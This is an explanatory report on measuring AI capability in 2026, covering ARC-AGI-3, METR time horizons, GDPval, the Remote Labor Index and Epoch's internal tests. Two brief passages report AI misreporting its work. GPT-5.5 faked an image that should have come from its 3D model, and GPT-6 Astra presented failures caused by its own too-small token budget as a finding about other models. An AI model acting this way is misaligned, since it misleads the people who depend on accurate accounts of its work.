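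Because of the squaring, a total of 25% could come from a system that finishes every game inefficiently or from one that plays a quarter of them perfectly and can't do the rest. ARC Prize found that leading models were closer to the second pattern. Once they understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected the first pattern, with AI systems still needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

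The score counts only actions, and a system can think for any length of time between them. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Ignoring the cost is reasonable if the question is how much experience a learner needs. But the score also leaves out what the system learned before its first move, which Chollet's formula includes in the denominator. Leaving that out is justified only if the games are so new that earlier training is of little use.

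### Eight months of scores

ARC-AGI-3 has 55 hidden games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The table gives scores on the first group. "Provider Adapter" is ARC Prize's name for the harness that uses a developer's own memory features.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
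| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable leads with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The split figures for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for Fable's 97.7%. ARC Prize lists that score without naming the harness, but it must come from the adapter if Fable scored 81.2% with the standard one.

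Most smaller models are still very bad at the ARC-AGI-3 games, including some that are good at the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%, but it scored 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with Sonnet's 72.4%. Some of that difference may come from the harness, but probably not all of it. The puzzles give the model the evidence it needs to work out a rule, while in the games it has to find that evidence itself, which seems to be a different ability.

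### Should a model keep its own reasoning?

In July, OpenAI complained that the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game from scratch at every move, although OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning. Sol had already finished *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI gave the example of one ARC-AGI-3 game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests. Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's memory settings.

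ARC Prize accepts that memory makes a large difference but argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness treats every company's model alike and tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. Astra did this well, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the moves it still had to make. The adapter measures how well the model does with the memory its developer designed for it.

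Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. The Next Web points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none," compared with 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort. Astra was also faster and cheaper with the adapter, using about half as many tokens on the games it solved with both harnesses.

ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses, which can contain strategies that people worked out. In early tests, researchers designed a harness around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of another game, tr87, from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on bp35 stayed at 0%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan.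 When a game's score was low, they reran it with a second model or setting and kept the better result.

A high score on the public games is weak evidence of how well a system will do on the hidden ones, which ARC Prize made harder and deliberately different. To show why it leaves public scores off its official leaderboard, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

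This worry doesn't apply to OpenAI's memory features, which are useful in any long conversation and contain no strategy for these games. The human testers also remembered what they had just been thinking. The adapter therefore seems the fairer test for comparing a model's learning with a person's, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

The choice of harness matters less to the comparison with people than one might expect from the argument about it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on the harder, hidden games with the harness that suited it less. By this measure, it had overtaken the average tester with either harness, though perhaps not a tester who was trying hard.

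### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize also runs an annual competition in which entries run without internet access and with limited computing power, and winners must publish their code. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen's system, Fields Model, came first on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% in the results announced on December 4. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Three other teams scored above 85%. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

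*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how another leading entry learns a game. It tests a guess about the rules by trying a few actions at a time. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files, which it can consult after its context window fills up. The underlying language model doesn't change during play. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard while running on a single graphics card for nine hours.

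These results weaken the suspicion that the high scores came from hidden games leaking when ARC Prize sent them to the companies' servers. An offline system couldn't have benefited from such a leak, and the competition uses a separate set of games. But Frieder and the other entrants built their systems for these tests, and Frieder used extra training for one version of each. ARC Prize warns in its own report against treating such systems as evidence of general intelligence, since their scores partly reflect their designers' ingenuity.

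### Practice on similar games

A commercial model could have had the same advantage without anyone outside the company knowing. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands of puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, have it attempt them, check the answers automatically, train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat. After a few million puzzles, very little in the real test would be unfamiliar, even if the model had never seen any of the test items.

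The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. It describes how Gemini 3 Deep Think, working on a puzzle that consisted only of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colors, but the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the test. The scores also suggest it. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains part of that gap, but a system with a general ability to learn new rules should not have found the change of format so hard.

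ARC Prize tried to make the third version of its test harder to prepare for. It compared pairs of games by writing one program that solved both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. It also kept 110 of the 135 games hidden and gave them mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. It wants the official leaderboard to include only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but it can't enforce this without seeing what the companies train on.

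The standard-harness score rose eightfold from Sol to Astra in less than two months. The scores can't show how much of the improvement came from better learning in general and how much from practice on similar games. Any such practice could have taught a good routine for unfamiliar games, though not the rules of the hidden ones: try every control, note what changes, guess the goal, and test the guess. That routine is a real skill, and testers who grew up with video games presumably had it too.

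Practice still counts as experience in Chollet's formula. If Astra needed a million practice games to acquire that routine and a person needed 50, the person learns far more efficiently, even if Astra then uses fewer actions in the next game. So the results are strong evidence that Astra can learn a new game of this kind in fewer actions than most people, but they don't establish that it learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's sense.

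Some researchers try to control for earlier training by starting with an untrained model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model only on ARC puzzles, including the worked examples in the puzzles it had to solve. It reached 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that even the oldest version of the test is far from beaten if one excludes large language models and systems trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. Training from scratch is a much stricter condition than people face, since they come to the puzzles with years of experience of objects and shapes.

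Existing models' scores on the day a new kind of test comes out may be the most informative, since nobody has had time to produce imitations of it. On ARC-AGI-3, those scores were all below 1%.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

Chollet's definition covers any skill a person can learn, and 135 puzzle games test only a small sample of those skills. The games involve no language or other people, and nothing changes while the player is thinking. ARC Prize said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this in September. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet," as The Next Web reports.

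ARC Prize had been less cautious when people were outperforming AI systems. In April, it wrote that AGI would be here "when a system can learn like a human," and called its human data "the receipt" showing that we didn't have it. Five months later, Astra beat the human baseline from that data on nearly every level. The two positions are consistent, though, because the ability to learn these games could be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient.

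The games don't test whether learning lasts. A system can forget each game once it ends without losing points, though a new employee who forgot each day's lessons by evening would be useless. *Continual-ARC* (2026) proposes a test of this. In its version for ARC-AGI-2, a system works through eight new puzzles for each of 25 rules, then takes a separate test on 100 puzzles it hasn't practiced.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test invention, meaning tasks that require a new idea. ARC Prize is also looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Most people rarely invent anything of note, so a system could fail a test like this and still learn as well as they do. ARC Prize could prevent that by keeping its old rule that at least two of about ten ordinary people must succeed at every task, but it would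 have to find tasks that require invention and that ordinary people can complete in 20 minutes.

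## How long a task can a system finish on its own?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are short, and a player can forget each one once it ends. But a programmer who spends a week on a new feature has to plan it, remember her earlier decisions, and notice when one was wrong. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures something close to this ability by finding how long a task can get before a system fails at it half the time.

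*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. According to METR's announcement of the paper (2025), the paper used task length because AI agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but struggled to string many together. METR's chart of the results became one of the best known in AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the chart helped inspire calls to slow down AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

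### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be looking up a fact, and a longer one might be training a program to sort data into categories. Each task comes with full instructions, and software scores the result.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. About four people typically attempt each task. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, METR counts it as a 4-hour task, since 4 is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8.

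Next, the AI system attempts every task, usually six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The formula is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

where p is the probability that the system succeeds at a task that takes people time t, and h is its 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

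Suppose a system has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.5. Each doubling of task length then multiplies its odds of success by about 0.61. The odds are even at 8 hours. At 16 hours they are 0.61 to 1, a 38% chance, and at 32 hours they are 0.37 to 1, a 27% chance. An 80% chance requires odds of 4 to 1, which means halving the 8 hours about 2.8 times, to roughly 70 minutes.

For this system to succeed four times out of five, its tasks therefore have to be about a seventh as long as its headline figure. With a slope of 1, the headline figure would still be 8 hours, but the 80% horizon would be about three hours and the chance of success on a 32-hour task would be only 12%.

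METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. In the first example, the 99% horizon would be about 50 seconds. To measure it, METR would need a large number of very short tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort the result.

### What an eight-hour horizon means

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher who also led the work on GPQA, begins by asking what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The figure measures the difficulty of tasks by how long people need to do them, not how long Opus can work. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

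Completing many short tasks doesn't give a system a long horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault, so the later work depends on what the earlier work uncovered.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

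Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, which matters to anyone who plans to rerun a system until it succeeds. If they were independent, four attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 94% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, under independence, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. The real figure was 83%, so a system that fails a task once will often fail it again.

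### From one hour to a working week

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. METR found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also said the models of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill office work, such as remote executive assistance.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also changed its testing software, but this affected the results less than the new tasks did. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. Because estimates rose for newer models and fell for older ones, the trend became steeper. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the expanded set of tasks, compared with every 165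 days on the original set.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
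| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All rows except the last are from January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so its later figures for the same models do not exactly match these.

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was half that, with an interval so wide that its true horizon might already have been well past her prediction. The interval was wide because finding where a system's success rate drops to 50% requires plenty of tasks that it fails, and METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than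 eight hours.

METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build much longer tasks. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the famous chart might soon be obsolete. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

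METR's November 20 update to its measurements adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) writes that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

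The new figures fit the earlier ones quite well. Seven months passed between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Astra, and a 12-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 46 hours in that time. But people's completion times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, as Faisal also reports. Timing four people on each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of skilled work, even if nobody gave up. METR has timed relatively few people doing the new tasks, so "a working week" is largely a judgment about how long the tasks would take.

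### Tasks that need judgment

Some of the new tasks have no answer that software can check. METR included them because it wants to know whether AI could automate AI research. It also investigated this question inside one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding which ideas are worth months of work, and a scoring program can't assess that.

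For one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. For another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have made some progress on designing tests. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," though a model can presumably clear that bar without designing tests that METR finds useful.

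One likely reason for the gap is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Software can reward working code millions of times, but finding out whether a research direction was good may take years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration on benchmarks was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Almost all of METR's original tasks were of the kind that developers can train for most easily.

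The judgment tasks are too few to support a trend. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify." They also differ in their relevance to general intelligence. Most adults, and probably most programmers, couldn't design a test that METR would want to use, so a model's failure to do so is evidence about automated research but has little bearing on general intelligence. The task involving philosophical arguments is more relevant because people did better on it.

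### How much to trust the human times

Every horizon depends on METR's estimates of how long people take, and some of those estimates are weak. METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, so it used an expert's estimate for those. Timings were scarcest for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

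*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. METR's method leaves out people who fail, so the 4-hour task above would still count as a 4-hour task if a fourth person gave up on it after 20 hours. Including failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

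An error that changes all the task times by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If all of METR's tasks really take people twice as long as it thinks, every model's horizon should be twice as long, but the growth from one model to the next is the same. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to about four months of progress. An error of that size matters much more for judging whether a system can do a particular job than for estimating roughly when systems will reach a given level. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would be a more serious problem because it could change the doubling time.

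METR suspects that its times are also too long because the people it hires have never seen the code before. An employee who worked on it last month might need far less time. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Anyone comparing an AI system with an experienced colleague should expect a shorter horizon than the published one.

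Even perfect timings of how long tasks take people would be of limited use if longer tasks were no harder for AI. In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian checked whether they are harder, using METR's results for 26 AI systems. They used item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty on a single scale. It rated a task as difficult if only the strongest systems solved it and as easy if nearly all of them did. They then compared each task's difficulty for AI with the time it takes people.

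Over the whole set, tasks that take people longer are clearly harder for AI. But between 2 and 30 minutes the relationship almost disappears, so a 25-minute task is hardly harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and appear as equal rises on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves, which allow for this flat region, predicted success on tasks not used to fit them better than METR's best method did, on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

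Nguyen and Fithian's estimates differ most from METR's for six earlier systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Their direct estimates of each system's ability, which aren't converted into human time, also followed METR's published horizons almost exactly once rescaled. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to which systems are more capable, even where its figures in minutes can't be taken literally.

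Their more troubling warning is that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not continue beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data. If 40-hour tasks turn out to be no harder for AI than 20-hour ones, a horizon could double with very little improvement in the system. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, makes a broader form of this objection. He argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but usually not how many times better, which we need to know to answer questions about the speed of progress.

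METR defends the trend mainly by pointing to the other curves it tried. In the original data, exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. This is a good reason to call the growth in measured horizons exponential, but it doesn't show whether a doubling always represents the same gain in ability.

### Tidy tasks and real work

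Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are too unrealistic to support the conclusion many people draw from the chart, that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR agrees that this conclusion doesn't follow, and says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs, which usually involve other people and goals that no program can score. Its own studies found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Their measured performance also fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which can pass code that is too poorly organized for anyone to use.

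Companies' internal records suggest that the difference is large. In November, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, as Faisal reports. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

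Those ratios probably overstate how far off METR's measurements are. Ramez Naam got the longer horizons by converting the models' scores on other benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But even a gap a quarter of that size would make the headline figures a poor guide to what happens when an employee hands over a task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

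Horizons can also make systems look weaker than they are. Cotra points out that by early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take one person many weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than most people expected and than the agents' horizons suggested. These jobs had unusually clear specifications. An agent writing a compiler can test it by compiling thousands of existing programs, and use each failure to find what to fix next. A nine-minute request from a colleague can be less clear, because it may depend on a conversation the agent didn't hear.

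A task's length is only part of what makes it hard for AI, and the clarity of its goal may currently matter just as much. METR's tasks vary greatly in length but were designed to be consistently clear, which is why the same systems can appear to have time horizons of minutes, days or months depending on who sets the tasks.

### Are long software tasks evidence of generality?

Long tasks test abilities that exams and short games miss. A system can answer some multiple-choice questions by guessing, but to finish a week of debugging it has to choose intermediate goals, keep track of what it has tried, and recover from its own mistakes. Even rare errors add up over many steps, so a system that succeeds either makes extremely few mistakes or, more plausibly, catches most of them. Because planning and correcting errors are useful in almost any kind of work, success on long tasks is better evidence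 of generality than a slightly higher score on a science exam.

METR's evidence comes from one field, software. As with exams, we can't assume that a machine that programs as well as a person has the other abilities we would expect of that person, especially if its developers have trained it intensively on code. METR itself expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a system might manage a week's work in one field and only a few minutes' work in another.

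METR has looked for time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth in several of them, though from different starting points. This is some evidence that progress is broad. But Nguyen and Fithian note that for video understanding, the time people took was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a wide range of labor-market tasks. Where human time doesn't predict success, a time horizon isn't meaningful, so an examiner who wanted to assess the range of a system's abilities this way would first need a different measure of difficulty for those fields.

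Time horizons are also a poor measure of how well a system learns. Suppose a programmer needs eight hours to add a payment system to a website and spends six of them reading the payment company's documentation. A model that read the documentation during training needs only the skill to do the remaining two hours of work, yet it gets credit for an eight-hour task. Another eight-hour task might consist entirely of tracing an unfamiliar fault, where earlier reading helps much less. This may partly explain why GPT-5 always succeeded at some two-hour tasks and always failed at others. METR could test learning separately from prior knowledge by setting long tasks in a newly invented programming language, which both the person and the system would have to learn on the job.

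## Can a system do the work people are paid for?

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an employment test that measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs on his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of AI, describes this test as even more demanding than requiring a robot to earn a degree as a student.

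The fraction depends on whether the examiner counts tasks or jobs. A machine that could do only 90% of the tasks in every job would score 90% by tasks and zero by jobs. Nilsson asked about jobs, but nearly everyone who has since tested AI on paid work has used tasks, because it is much easier to give a machine a task than a whole job.

### The $100 billion threshold

The best-known attempt to define AGI in terms of money comes from Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, the terms gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI's board decided that AGI had been achieved. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial definition in 2023. Under that definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could generate the maximum total profit its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

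The companies revised the contract in October 2025. The new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI and let Microsoft keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI came first. Revenue sharing would still end once the panel verified AGI. That provision apparently no longer applies, since Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI no longer triggers anything.

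A profit threshold is a poor measure of ability, though it makes some sense in a contract between investors, who care about getting their money back. A company can make large profits without a generally intelligent system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly by selling advertisements. And if two companies released equally brilliant systems in the same week, competition could push prices down until neither made a profit, without making the systems any less capable.

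### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures paid work more directly. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within each sector it includes the occupations with the highest total wages, as long as at least 60% of the work is digital. This gives 44 occupations, from compliance officers and film editors to concierges and police supervisors, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

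Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew on their own work to write 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client, using a price list and international standards. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

For the 220 tasks OpenAI has made public, another expert in the same occupation compares the professional's work with the model's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The blinding isn't perfect, because some models' work has recognizable features and Grok's occasionally included the name "Grok". Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time, so the results depend considerably on who does the grading.

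Claude Opus 4.1 did best at the launch, with work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that model, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which an AI judge compares models with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a score of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on this version, but the score is a relative rating, like a chess player's, and doesn't show how the model compares with a professional.

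A model that usually beats the professional may still save less time than one would expect. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes over work that took an expert 404 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast. But an expert needs about 109 minutes to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert then redoes the task whenever the model's work isn't better than a professional's, which for GPT-5 was 61% of the time. The average time is

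4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which makes the expert only about 12% faster than working alone. With a success rate of 85%, the same calculation gives 174 minutes, or a little over twice as fast. Even a perfect model would make the expert only about three and a half times as fast, for as long as somebody spends 109 minutes checking its work.

Employers can't easily skip checking a model's work. When other experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they most often rated its work usable but worse than the professional's. They rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning it would have done real harm, such as by giving a wrong diagnosis. That is at most about one in 50 of all the work GPT-5 submitted, but few employers would keep someone who made such mistakes that often.

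### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also created Humanity's Last Exam, built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from complete projects collected from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork. They excluded work that needed a physical presence, a team or conversations with the client, as well as work that graders couldn't inspect in a web browser. They kept 240 of the 550 projects, and these cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

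One project supplies photographs of a set of earbuds and asks for a 3D model and five animations. Projects took freelancers an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Ten projects are public, and the other 230 determine the scores.

Three graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that a majority of graders accept. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly every project fails. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

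The best system at the launch in October 2025, an agent called Manus, automated 2.5% of projects. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 in total out of a possible $143,991. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 had 8.3% and GPT-5.5 had 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Those scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

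Some of the increase comes from a better harness. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 per project, and the first systems had only an hour to work. Fable had up to 24 hours, a $150 budget, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized its drafts. But the harness can't explain all of the increase. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though it already had more time and software than the first systems.

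### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects acceptably. Different pass marks explain little of this gap, since graders on both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's and count equal quality as a success.

Project length looks like a better explanation, though the evidence is mixed. The freelance projects took people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, and models did worse on longer tasks when GDPval launched. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer, so it doesn't report time horizons for them. For example, models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

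The kind of work probably matters most. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and end in a document or a spreadsheet. The freelance projects lean heavily towards 3D models, video, architecture and sound, partly because graders had to be able to see or hear the result. At the launch, graders found poor quality in 46% of the AI systems' submissions. They found missing parts in 36%, such as a video that ran for eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested, and corrupted files in 18%.

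A freelancer would notice such a mistake by watching the video. Models are much worse at checking work they have to look at or listen to, and some signs of this weakness appear in GDPval too. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its pages to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared, and graders preferred its work five percentage points more often.

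The same weakness makes it hard to replace human graders with AI. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture that should have come from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right program.

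Neither score therefore estimates how much paid work AI can do. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations in the US wage data that the researchers used, and Brand and Burnham point out that there is far more remote work than the Remote Labor Index includes. Test designers can get almost any result by changing the mix of work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, deliberately choose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. That selection may suit investors, but it is poorly suited to testing generality. The best model scores 12% on this test.

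### Tasks from a real office

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, so it did not have to choose a sample of tasks from the whole economy. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, and the work on every task would still have needed revision.

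In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Meeting other requirements doesn't make up for a mistake like this, because the mistake makes the conclusion wrong.

The average also understates what the models can do at Epoch. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that work. If examiners keep removing tasks that AI can already do, scores can stay low even as people hand more work to AI.

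### A judge who chooses the job

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) calls for a test that developers can't prepare for at all, which he names the Turing-AGI test. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject to do on it. For example, the subject might first train as a call center operator, then take real calls and get feedback on them. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled professional.

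This design has three advantages over GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The machine has to learn on the job, it has to deal with other people, and its developers can't tune it to one job because they don't know beforehand whether the judge will choose a call center or a law office.

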